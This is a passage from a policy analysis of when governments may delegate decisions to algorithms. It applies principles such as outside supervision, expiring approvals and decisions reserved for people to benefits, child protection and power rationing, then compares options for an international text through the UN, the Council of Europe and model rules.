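Complaints alone cannot satisfy the tenth principle. Orwat and colleagues point out that a small error in an algorithm can affect a large part of the population, and that the people affected often cannot detect or prove what happened. Someone with access to all the decisions therefore has to look for patterns. The European Law Institute's model rules provide for such outside supervision. Whoever examines the decisions must also choose which differences between groups matter and how much harm is acceptable. Orwat and colleagues regard these as value choices, which may lack democratic legitimacy if technical experts make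 them.

Expiry seems to have the least support in existing law, though France comes close by requiring fresh approval of a revised algorithm. The test is whether today's evidence would justify starting the delegation now. According to Recht, some medical risk scores remain unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. The law can change too. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* page summarises an official August 2025 investigation into a system that cancelled people's income support without considering their circumstances. The page's title describes the problem as a system that stayed the same after the law changed.

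There is also a political reason for approvals to expire. Stone and Mittelstadt cite research suggesting that the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the more reluctant people are to question its legitimacy. With a fixed expiry date, someone has to question it anyway. But renewal can become a formality, or a delegation can lapse when nobody is ready to take over. Each approval should therefore specify what will replace the system if the approval ends.

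### The four test cases

The table compares the result under the data protection criteria alone with the result under the eleven principles.

| Case | Data protection criteria alone | The eleven principles |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Child benefit | Prohibit full automation unless an exception applies, and treat age and disputed residence alike | Allow it for clear facts; a person decides disputed residence |
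| (b) Fraud score | May not apply, because an investigator decides whether to stop the benefit | Allow the score on conditions |
| (c) Removal of a child | Do not restrict a score that a judge merely weighs | Forbid determinative use; restrict supportive use |
| (d) Power cuts | Do not apply without personal data | Allow automatic cuts under an approved ranking; forbid a model from choosing the priorities |

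Case (a) is easy as long as the software detects the applications it cannot decide. If a child's residence is in dispute, it should stop and pass the file to an official. The agency might also let the software accept late applications, a discretion used only in the family's favour. The main risk is a coding mistake that underpays the family of every child born in a particular month. Each family loses a little and may not notice, so the agency has to compare payments across all families. The agency also needs a new approval whenever parliament changes the benefit rules.

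In case (b), the two routes to suitability lead to different answers. The Australian drafters list starting an investigation as an example of judgement, so the 2004 view would generally not leave that decision to software. But an investigation usually reveals whether there was fraud, so someone can check the outcomes. The second route seems better here, because officials who choose whom to investigate by instinct aren't following a clear rule either.

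The agency could learn how good the score is by investigating some claims chosen at random. Suppose it can investigate 1,000 claims a year, and would find fraud in 30 if it chose them at random but in 120 if it used the score. With the score, it would investigate 880 honest claimants instead of 970. But suppose 600 of those 880 belong to a minority that makes up a fifth of all claimants. Under random selection, the agency would have investigated about 194 honest claimants from that minority, so using the score triples the burden on the minority while reducing the total.

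The sixth principle supports using this score, but the tenth is a strong reason to reject it. One compromise is a partial lottery, which Wang and colleagues suggest for scarce resources such as college places. The agency would pick claims to investigate at random from all those scoring above a modest threshold. It would find less fraud than with the full score but spread the investigations more evenly. In either case, it should keep paying claimants during an investigation, so that a wrong selection can be reversed.

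Case (c) fails because the removal of a child is on the reserved list, so software may not decide it. It would also fail the suitability test. According to Wang and colleagues, the screening score in Allegheny County is used to represent a family's risk of maltreatment, but it predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of repeated reports within two years. Foster placement depends partly on what officials do, so if they have removed children from poor families too readily, the model may learn to recommend more such removals. Even a perfect forecast of danger at home would not show whether the child would be safer elsewhere, or whether regular help would make the home safe.

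Supportive use is harder to judge. A score might help a child protection service decide which of 50 reports to read first, provided it ranks them better than the service's current method and someone reads every report. A judge deciding whether to remove a child has the whole file and little need for a score. If she sees one at all, she should record a preliminary view beforehand.

In case (d) the principles separate the ranking of districts from the power cuts. Whether a hospital should come before a water pumping station depends on what people value, so nobody can check the answer by waiting for the outcome. A publicly accountable body should therefore approve the priorities, and software can then apply them in seconds. An outside body would check whether the same poor district loses power every time, and the company could rotate the cuts among districts of equal rank. Its engineers would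 have to practise disconnecting districts by hand, and the ranking would need renewing when a hospital opened or the network changed.

### Where the principles conflict

Openness can make a system work less well. Wang and colleagues describe a score that would have allocated kidneys according to how long patients were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to receive one, which would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their own kidneys. The score was rejected partly for this reason. Similarly, a dishonest claimant who knows the exact weights in a fraud score can use them to avoid detection.

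The agency in case (b) could publish the score's purpose, the types of data it uses and the test results, and give the exact weights only to a supervisor. An honest claimant under investigation would still need to know which facts raised her score so that she could correct any that were wrong, even though each such disclosure reveals a little about how the score works.

Requiring proof that a system works may conflict with protecting the people it is tested on, because an operator cannot learn how a system affects people without using it on someone. The operator can reduce the risk by first running the system in the background while officials decide the same cases without seeing its output. If officials continue to decide a random share of cases afterwards, they also keep their skills, so the same spending supports both the comparison with people and the ability to return decisions to them.

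Silent testing can show how often the system and the officials disagree, but it may not show who was right. It also misses changes in behaviour that begin only when people know about the system.

### When delay or a worse decision costs lives

Most of the principles add no delay when a decision is made. Months before a shortage, a legislature can settle who has the power to ration electricity, who is accountable for it and which districts have priority. Only principles that put a person between the system's output and its effect cause delay. In an emergency, that person should instead approve the rule beforehand or review the result as soon as the danger has passed.

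Whether an engineer should have to approve each power cut depends on how many deaths her approval would prevent and how many it would cause. Suppose that in 100 shortages the grid software would cut power to the wrong district five times, killing one person each time, and that the engineer would prevent four of these deaths. Suppose also that the ten-minute wait for her approval would let the whole grid fail in two of the 100 shortages, killing 20 people each time. Requiring her approval would then cause 40 deaths to prevent four. It would save lives overall only if the delay caused the grid to fail in fewer than one in 500 shortages.

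Leaving a decision to people can lead to deaths even when it causes no delay, if they decide worse than an automated system would. Meehl's evidence suggests that this happens in some fields. If lawmakers reserved a decision for people only because they believed people make fewer mistakes, they should take it off the reserved list when good evidence shows otherwise. If they reserved it for reasons of authority or responsibility, such evidence does not refute those reasons, but it does show the harm the reservation causes. Lawmakers who keep the reservation should publish an estimate of the lives lost and review the reservation at fixed intervals, as they would a delegation.

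An operator acting alone should not be able to override a reserved decision, even with good figures. It has an interest in the result, and the figures may contain a disputed choice. The kidney score, for instance, would have counted years of life. That measure will usually put a patient of 30 ahead of one of 60, but a calculation alone cannot establish that the older patient has a weaker claim.

This suggests an order of priority. Legal power and a named party who answers for the decision come first, because operators can arrange both in advance and neither causes deaths. Reserved decisions come next, and only a lawmaker may change which decisions are reserved. Among the arrangements that remain, the operator chooses the one that causes the least serious harm, counting harm from delay and human error. Reasons, review and publication can wait until an emergency is over, but the operator must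 still provide them. Anyone who rejects this order and always decides by the number of lives saved would have to accept that any operator with a sufficiently accurate system may take over any decision.

An emergency may leave no time to prepare. If an earthquake produces more emergency calls than the dispatchers can answer, a health minister with emergency powers might let untested software send ambulances for a week. The software should be compared with leaving calls unanswered, not with an experienced dispatcher on a normal day. Wang and colleagues similarly write that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. The permission should end after the week unless the minister can justify renewing it, because more dispatchers may have arrived by then.

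## Should there be one general text, and who could adopt it?

States could adopt one general text of principles on delegation, or keep writing separate rules for each sector, as they have done for platform work and are trying to do for weapons.

### The dispute over form

Sector rules protect only the people they name. The EU's directive on platform work, for instance, covers couriers but not warehouse employees. A general text would cover both groups, as well as uses of software that no legislator has considered yet.

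A single decision can also involve several countries. A shopkeeper in Ghana may lose her account with a Californian company that runs its software in Ireland. If all three countries had adopted a general text, she would have the same minimum rights in each, though the text would not determine which court she should go to.

The third argument is that many countries have no rules of their own and use systems built elsewhere. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the United States and China have most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities. A government that buys a benefits system from abroad could write an international minimum standard into the contract before its parliament passed any law.

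The main objection to a general text is that principles broad enough to cover both weapons and welfare may be too vague to settle particular cases. If a text required "appropriate human control", both an army that released a weapon over a city for a week and a benefit agency that gives its officials 96 seconds per case could claim to comply. Sector rules are easier to enforce. For example, a Californian employee can find out what her employer had to do before dismissing her, and the state's labor commissioner can act if the employer failed to do it.

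Vagueness is a bigger problem for some principles than for others. Whether anyone was named in advance to answer for a system and whether permission to use it has expired are yes-or-no questions, whether the system is used for missiles or housing benefits. But the reasons for having a person decide differ between war, courts and work, so one sentence can hardly settle all three. A general text could therefore cover who may delegate decisions, who answers for the system and how long permission lasts, and leave sector rules to define most of the decisions reserved for people.

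### Are there already too many texts?

Opponents of a general text can also point to the number of existing declarations. *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Lane, 2022) examined whether 99 laws, guidelines and other initiatives that affect AI clarify how existing human rights law applies to it. The study included only initiatives available in English and adopted before June 2022.

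Her concern is practical. People harmed by a system need to know when they can claim a violation of their rights and where to bring the claim. A government needs to know where its duties end when a public body uses a private firm's system. The firm needs to know which standards it should follow and how they apply to its daily work.

Lane concludes that many of the initiatives make the law more certain and partly compensate for its gaps, but that further clarification is badly needed, especially on the responsibilities of private AI companies and on rights other than privacy and data protection. The number of existing texts is therefore a weak objection to a new one, as long as it addresses what the others leave unclear. Her review predates the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, but the Convention still lets each party choose how to cover most companies.

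### An international AI bill of human rights

In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), the international lawyer Yuval Shany proposes a general text with seven rights. They concern access to AI systems, privacy, algorithmic bias, transparency, manipulation, human decisions and interaction, and accountability for harm.

Shany thinks most existing texts have the wrong level of detail. The main human rights treaties typically contain ten to thirty rights, and often set out what each one covers, whom it binds and when a state may restrict it. The Framework Convention is vaguer than these treaties, and the AI Act is much more technical. The Convention's drafters considered a detailed list of rights, but people involved in the negotiations told Shany that the drafters dropped it because they did not think it was politically feasible.

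The right to a human decision would apply to significant matters such as immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not to the content of a social media feed. It would also cover automated recommendations that human decision-makers routinely follow, as in the SCHUFA ruling. Shany adds a right to human interaction in sensitive relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or welfare officer and claimant. Under this right, a claimant could object to dealing only with a chatbot even if she received every payment she was due.

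Neither right would exclude machines altogether. Shany would accept automated decisions with effective human oversight, or with an accessible appeal to a person who can really reconsider them. A state could also restrict the right by law if doing so was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, so software could keep calculating taxes and issuing parking tickets. But he finds the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR too generous. In criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions, he would not accept consent as a reason to rely on software alone.

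Shany bases the right partly on dignity, because people may find it humiliating to be subject to a machine's authority. An appeal does not fully answer that concern, since they have already been subject to that authority by the time a human hears the appeal. In practice, his proposal is mostly a right to opt out or to contest a decision, plus a few decisions reserved for humans. It would help the claimant in case (b) if investigators nearly always followed the fraud score. It would do little for the residents in case (d), because nobody can opt out of a ranking that has to include every district.

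Shany discussed the idea in four consultations with experts. Most supported human rights standards for AI, but they disagreed about whether a new bill was necessary. Some preferred to let judges and scholars develop existing rights gradually and to work sector by sector. Many human rights advocates also fear that adding rights dilutes existing ones, or that asking for a new right concedes that the old ones do not apply.

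Shany replies that judges who stretch old rights too far provoke a political backlash, and that representative bodies have more legitimacy to create new rights. His argument is a good reason for governments or parliaments to write the text, but it fits less well with his suggestion that a professional association or academic institution could adopt a first, non-binding version.

### The Council of Europe

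The Council of Europe has long written both treaties and recommendations for its member states. Its legal co-operation committee, which prepared the handbook on administrative law, will start with a feasibility study on whether AI in policing, the administration of justice, and borders and migration needs a separate instrument. The Council of Europe says the committee will choose its next steps after seeing the results.

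In the Council of Europe's *Draft Concept Note Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Policing* (2023), a working group gave three reasons for choosing these fields: authorities in them have far more power than the people they deal with, a mistake can deprive someone of liberty or a fair trial, and officials lacked common standards. The group favoured a recommendation over other forms of text.

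One of the group's examples is iBorderCtrl, an experimental EU-funded lie detector used at border posts in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. It asked travellers questions and looked for signs of lying in 38 small movements, such as those of the eyes. If it classed their answers as honest, they received a code to cross the border. Otherwise, they had to see a guard. A rule like Poland's for visas, which requires an official only for refusals, would permit this system, even though travellers reach the guard already marked as suspected liars.

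A recommendation on these three fields would still be a sector text, though a broad one. It would not cover credit, employment or the electricity supply.

### The United Nations

The UN has a wider membership but has given its AI forum a weaker mandate. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in resolution 79/325. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first universal forum under an Assembly mandate where governments and others can deliberate together on AI governance. According to the United Nations, the resolution lists "robust human oversight" among its themes. But the Dialogue, which the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency) describes as a way to exchange experience and build common approaches, does not negotiate rules.

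The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Its main product was a summary by the two chairs. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement, including AI's promise for development and the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. Human rights and the protection of children were also recurring themes.

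Civil society groups wanted firmer limits in the summary. CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists requests for bans on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and lethal uses of AI, among others. Most of these bans would prohibit a use whether a person or a system makes the decision, so they would not replace a rule on delegation.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to stating such a rule. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that he said in Geneva that AI can inform decisions in justice, healthcare and policing but "humans must decide and answer". Taken literally, this would rule out determinative use in all three fields, even for a speeding fine. The speech binds no one, but a government could propose the sentence as a starting point when the Dialogue meets again in New York on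 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provides evidence for these discussions. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call. In a preliminary report a week before the Dialogue, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). It also warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. The panel could help with delegation by collecting tests of human oversight from many countries, since few governments can run enough of their own.

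### Technical standards

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, develop voluntary standards through their national members. Their joint committee on AI has worked on guidance for human oversight. A standard could supply details that a general text would leave out, such as how to plant false cases among an overseer's files or how to estimate the number of cases she can check in an hour. Contracts can require compliance with a standard, and a law that refers to one can give it legal force.

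But a technical committee has no authority to say whether software may decide to remove a child from a family. Even technical agreement is getting harder. The IEC's secretary-general, Philippe Metzger, told Stokel-Walker that the world has become much more fragmented and consensus much harder to reach.

### What governments want

The United States is the clearest opponent of a global text. "We totally reject global governance of AI," White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He objected to bureaucracies and centralised control. *US Rejects Global AI Control, Pushes Sovereign Tech Stack at Delhi Summit* (2026) reports that he wants AI governance to remain local and serve national interests. These objections apply less to model rules, which each country can change or ignore.

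China's ambassador in Geneva spoke at the Dialogue about closing the gaps between countries (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026). EJIL: Talk! points out that the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, doesn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. That doesn't necessarily mean China opposes reserving decisions for people, since its Supreme People's Court reserves rulings for judges.

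In its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union said it wants AI governance grounded in international human rights law and offered to share its experience of regulation, but it did not ask for a treaty. It measured success by greater clarity about opportunities and challenges, and by countries' willingness to keep working together.

Developing countries put more emphasis on money and skills. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for existing commitments to come with financing and measurable progress. But the disagreement about human rights is not simply between rich and poor countries. Uruguay and Australia both referred to human rights law in their statements, while Japan did not mention human rights.

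According to EJIL: Talk!, access to AI, together with the capacity to govern it, is the theme most likely to produce commitments. Because Shany's list begins with a right of access, this suggests a possible bargain. Developing countries might accept limits on delegation if the same text helped them obtain and examine AI systems. They would need that help to follow the limits, since an agency without technical staff cannot test a system it has bought.

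### A treaty, a recommendation or model rules

A treaty works best when its duties are precise, enough states ratify it and someone can enforce it. The Framework Convention has only one ratification so far. The experts Shany consulted broadly agreed that a global treaty on AI rights was unlikely, and that the contents of any such treaty would probably be weak. They were only slightly more hopeful about a protocol to a regional human rights treaty. Such a protocol could rely on an existing court. A treaty makes most sense where one state's restraint depends on that of others, as with weapons that target people.

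A recommendation is easier to adopt, but governments can ignore it unless they have to report on specific points. A government asked to describe how it promotes human oversight can answer at length without revealing anything. It would find evasion harder if it had to state which decisions software makes alone, who approved each use and when the approval expires.

Recommendations and declarations can also become binding later. The best-known precedent Shany cites is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Private groups began drafting lists of rights during the Second World War, including one that the novelist H. G. Wells started in 1940. The UN adopted the Declaration in 1948 and turned its contents into two treaties in 1966, which took effect in 1976.

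His other precedent concerns business. In 2008 John Ruggie, a UN special representative, published a framework on companies and human rights that led to the UN Guiding Principles of 2011. These influenced a 2024 EU directive that requires large companies to look for human rights harms and address them. Attempts to agree on a global treaty on the subject have failed so far.

Both texts gave later lawmakers something definite to work with. The Declaration listed rights, and the Guiding Principles set out a task for companies. Both eventually led to binding law, but many declarations never do. The process was also slow, taking 28 years from the Declaration to the two treaties that made its rights binding, and 13 years from the Guiding Principles to the directive. An agency might replace its software several times in that period.

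Model rules can become law sooner, because each parliament can enact them without waiting for other countries. They help most where a government has few specialist drafters. Dozens of states have based legislation on UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. However, a state can leave out the parts it dislikes, and governments have less reason to copy rules that restrict their own software than they had to copy rules that made trade easier. Model rules therefore suit attribution and explanations better than reserved decisions.

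The most promising approach is probably a recommendation with specific reporting duties and model provisions, followed by treaties on the few decisions where states need assurances from one another. A small group of countries could begin. Donmez reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, argued in Geneva that countries acting together can shape AI governance before all 193 members agree. The United States could stay out, but American companies would have to follow the rules when doing business in participating countries that had put them into law.
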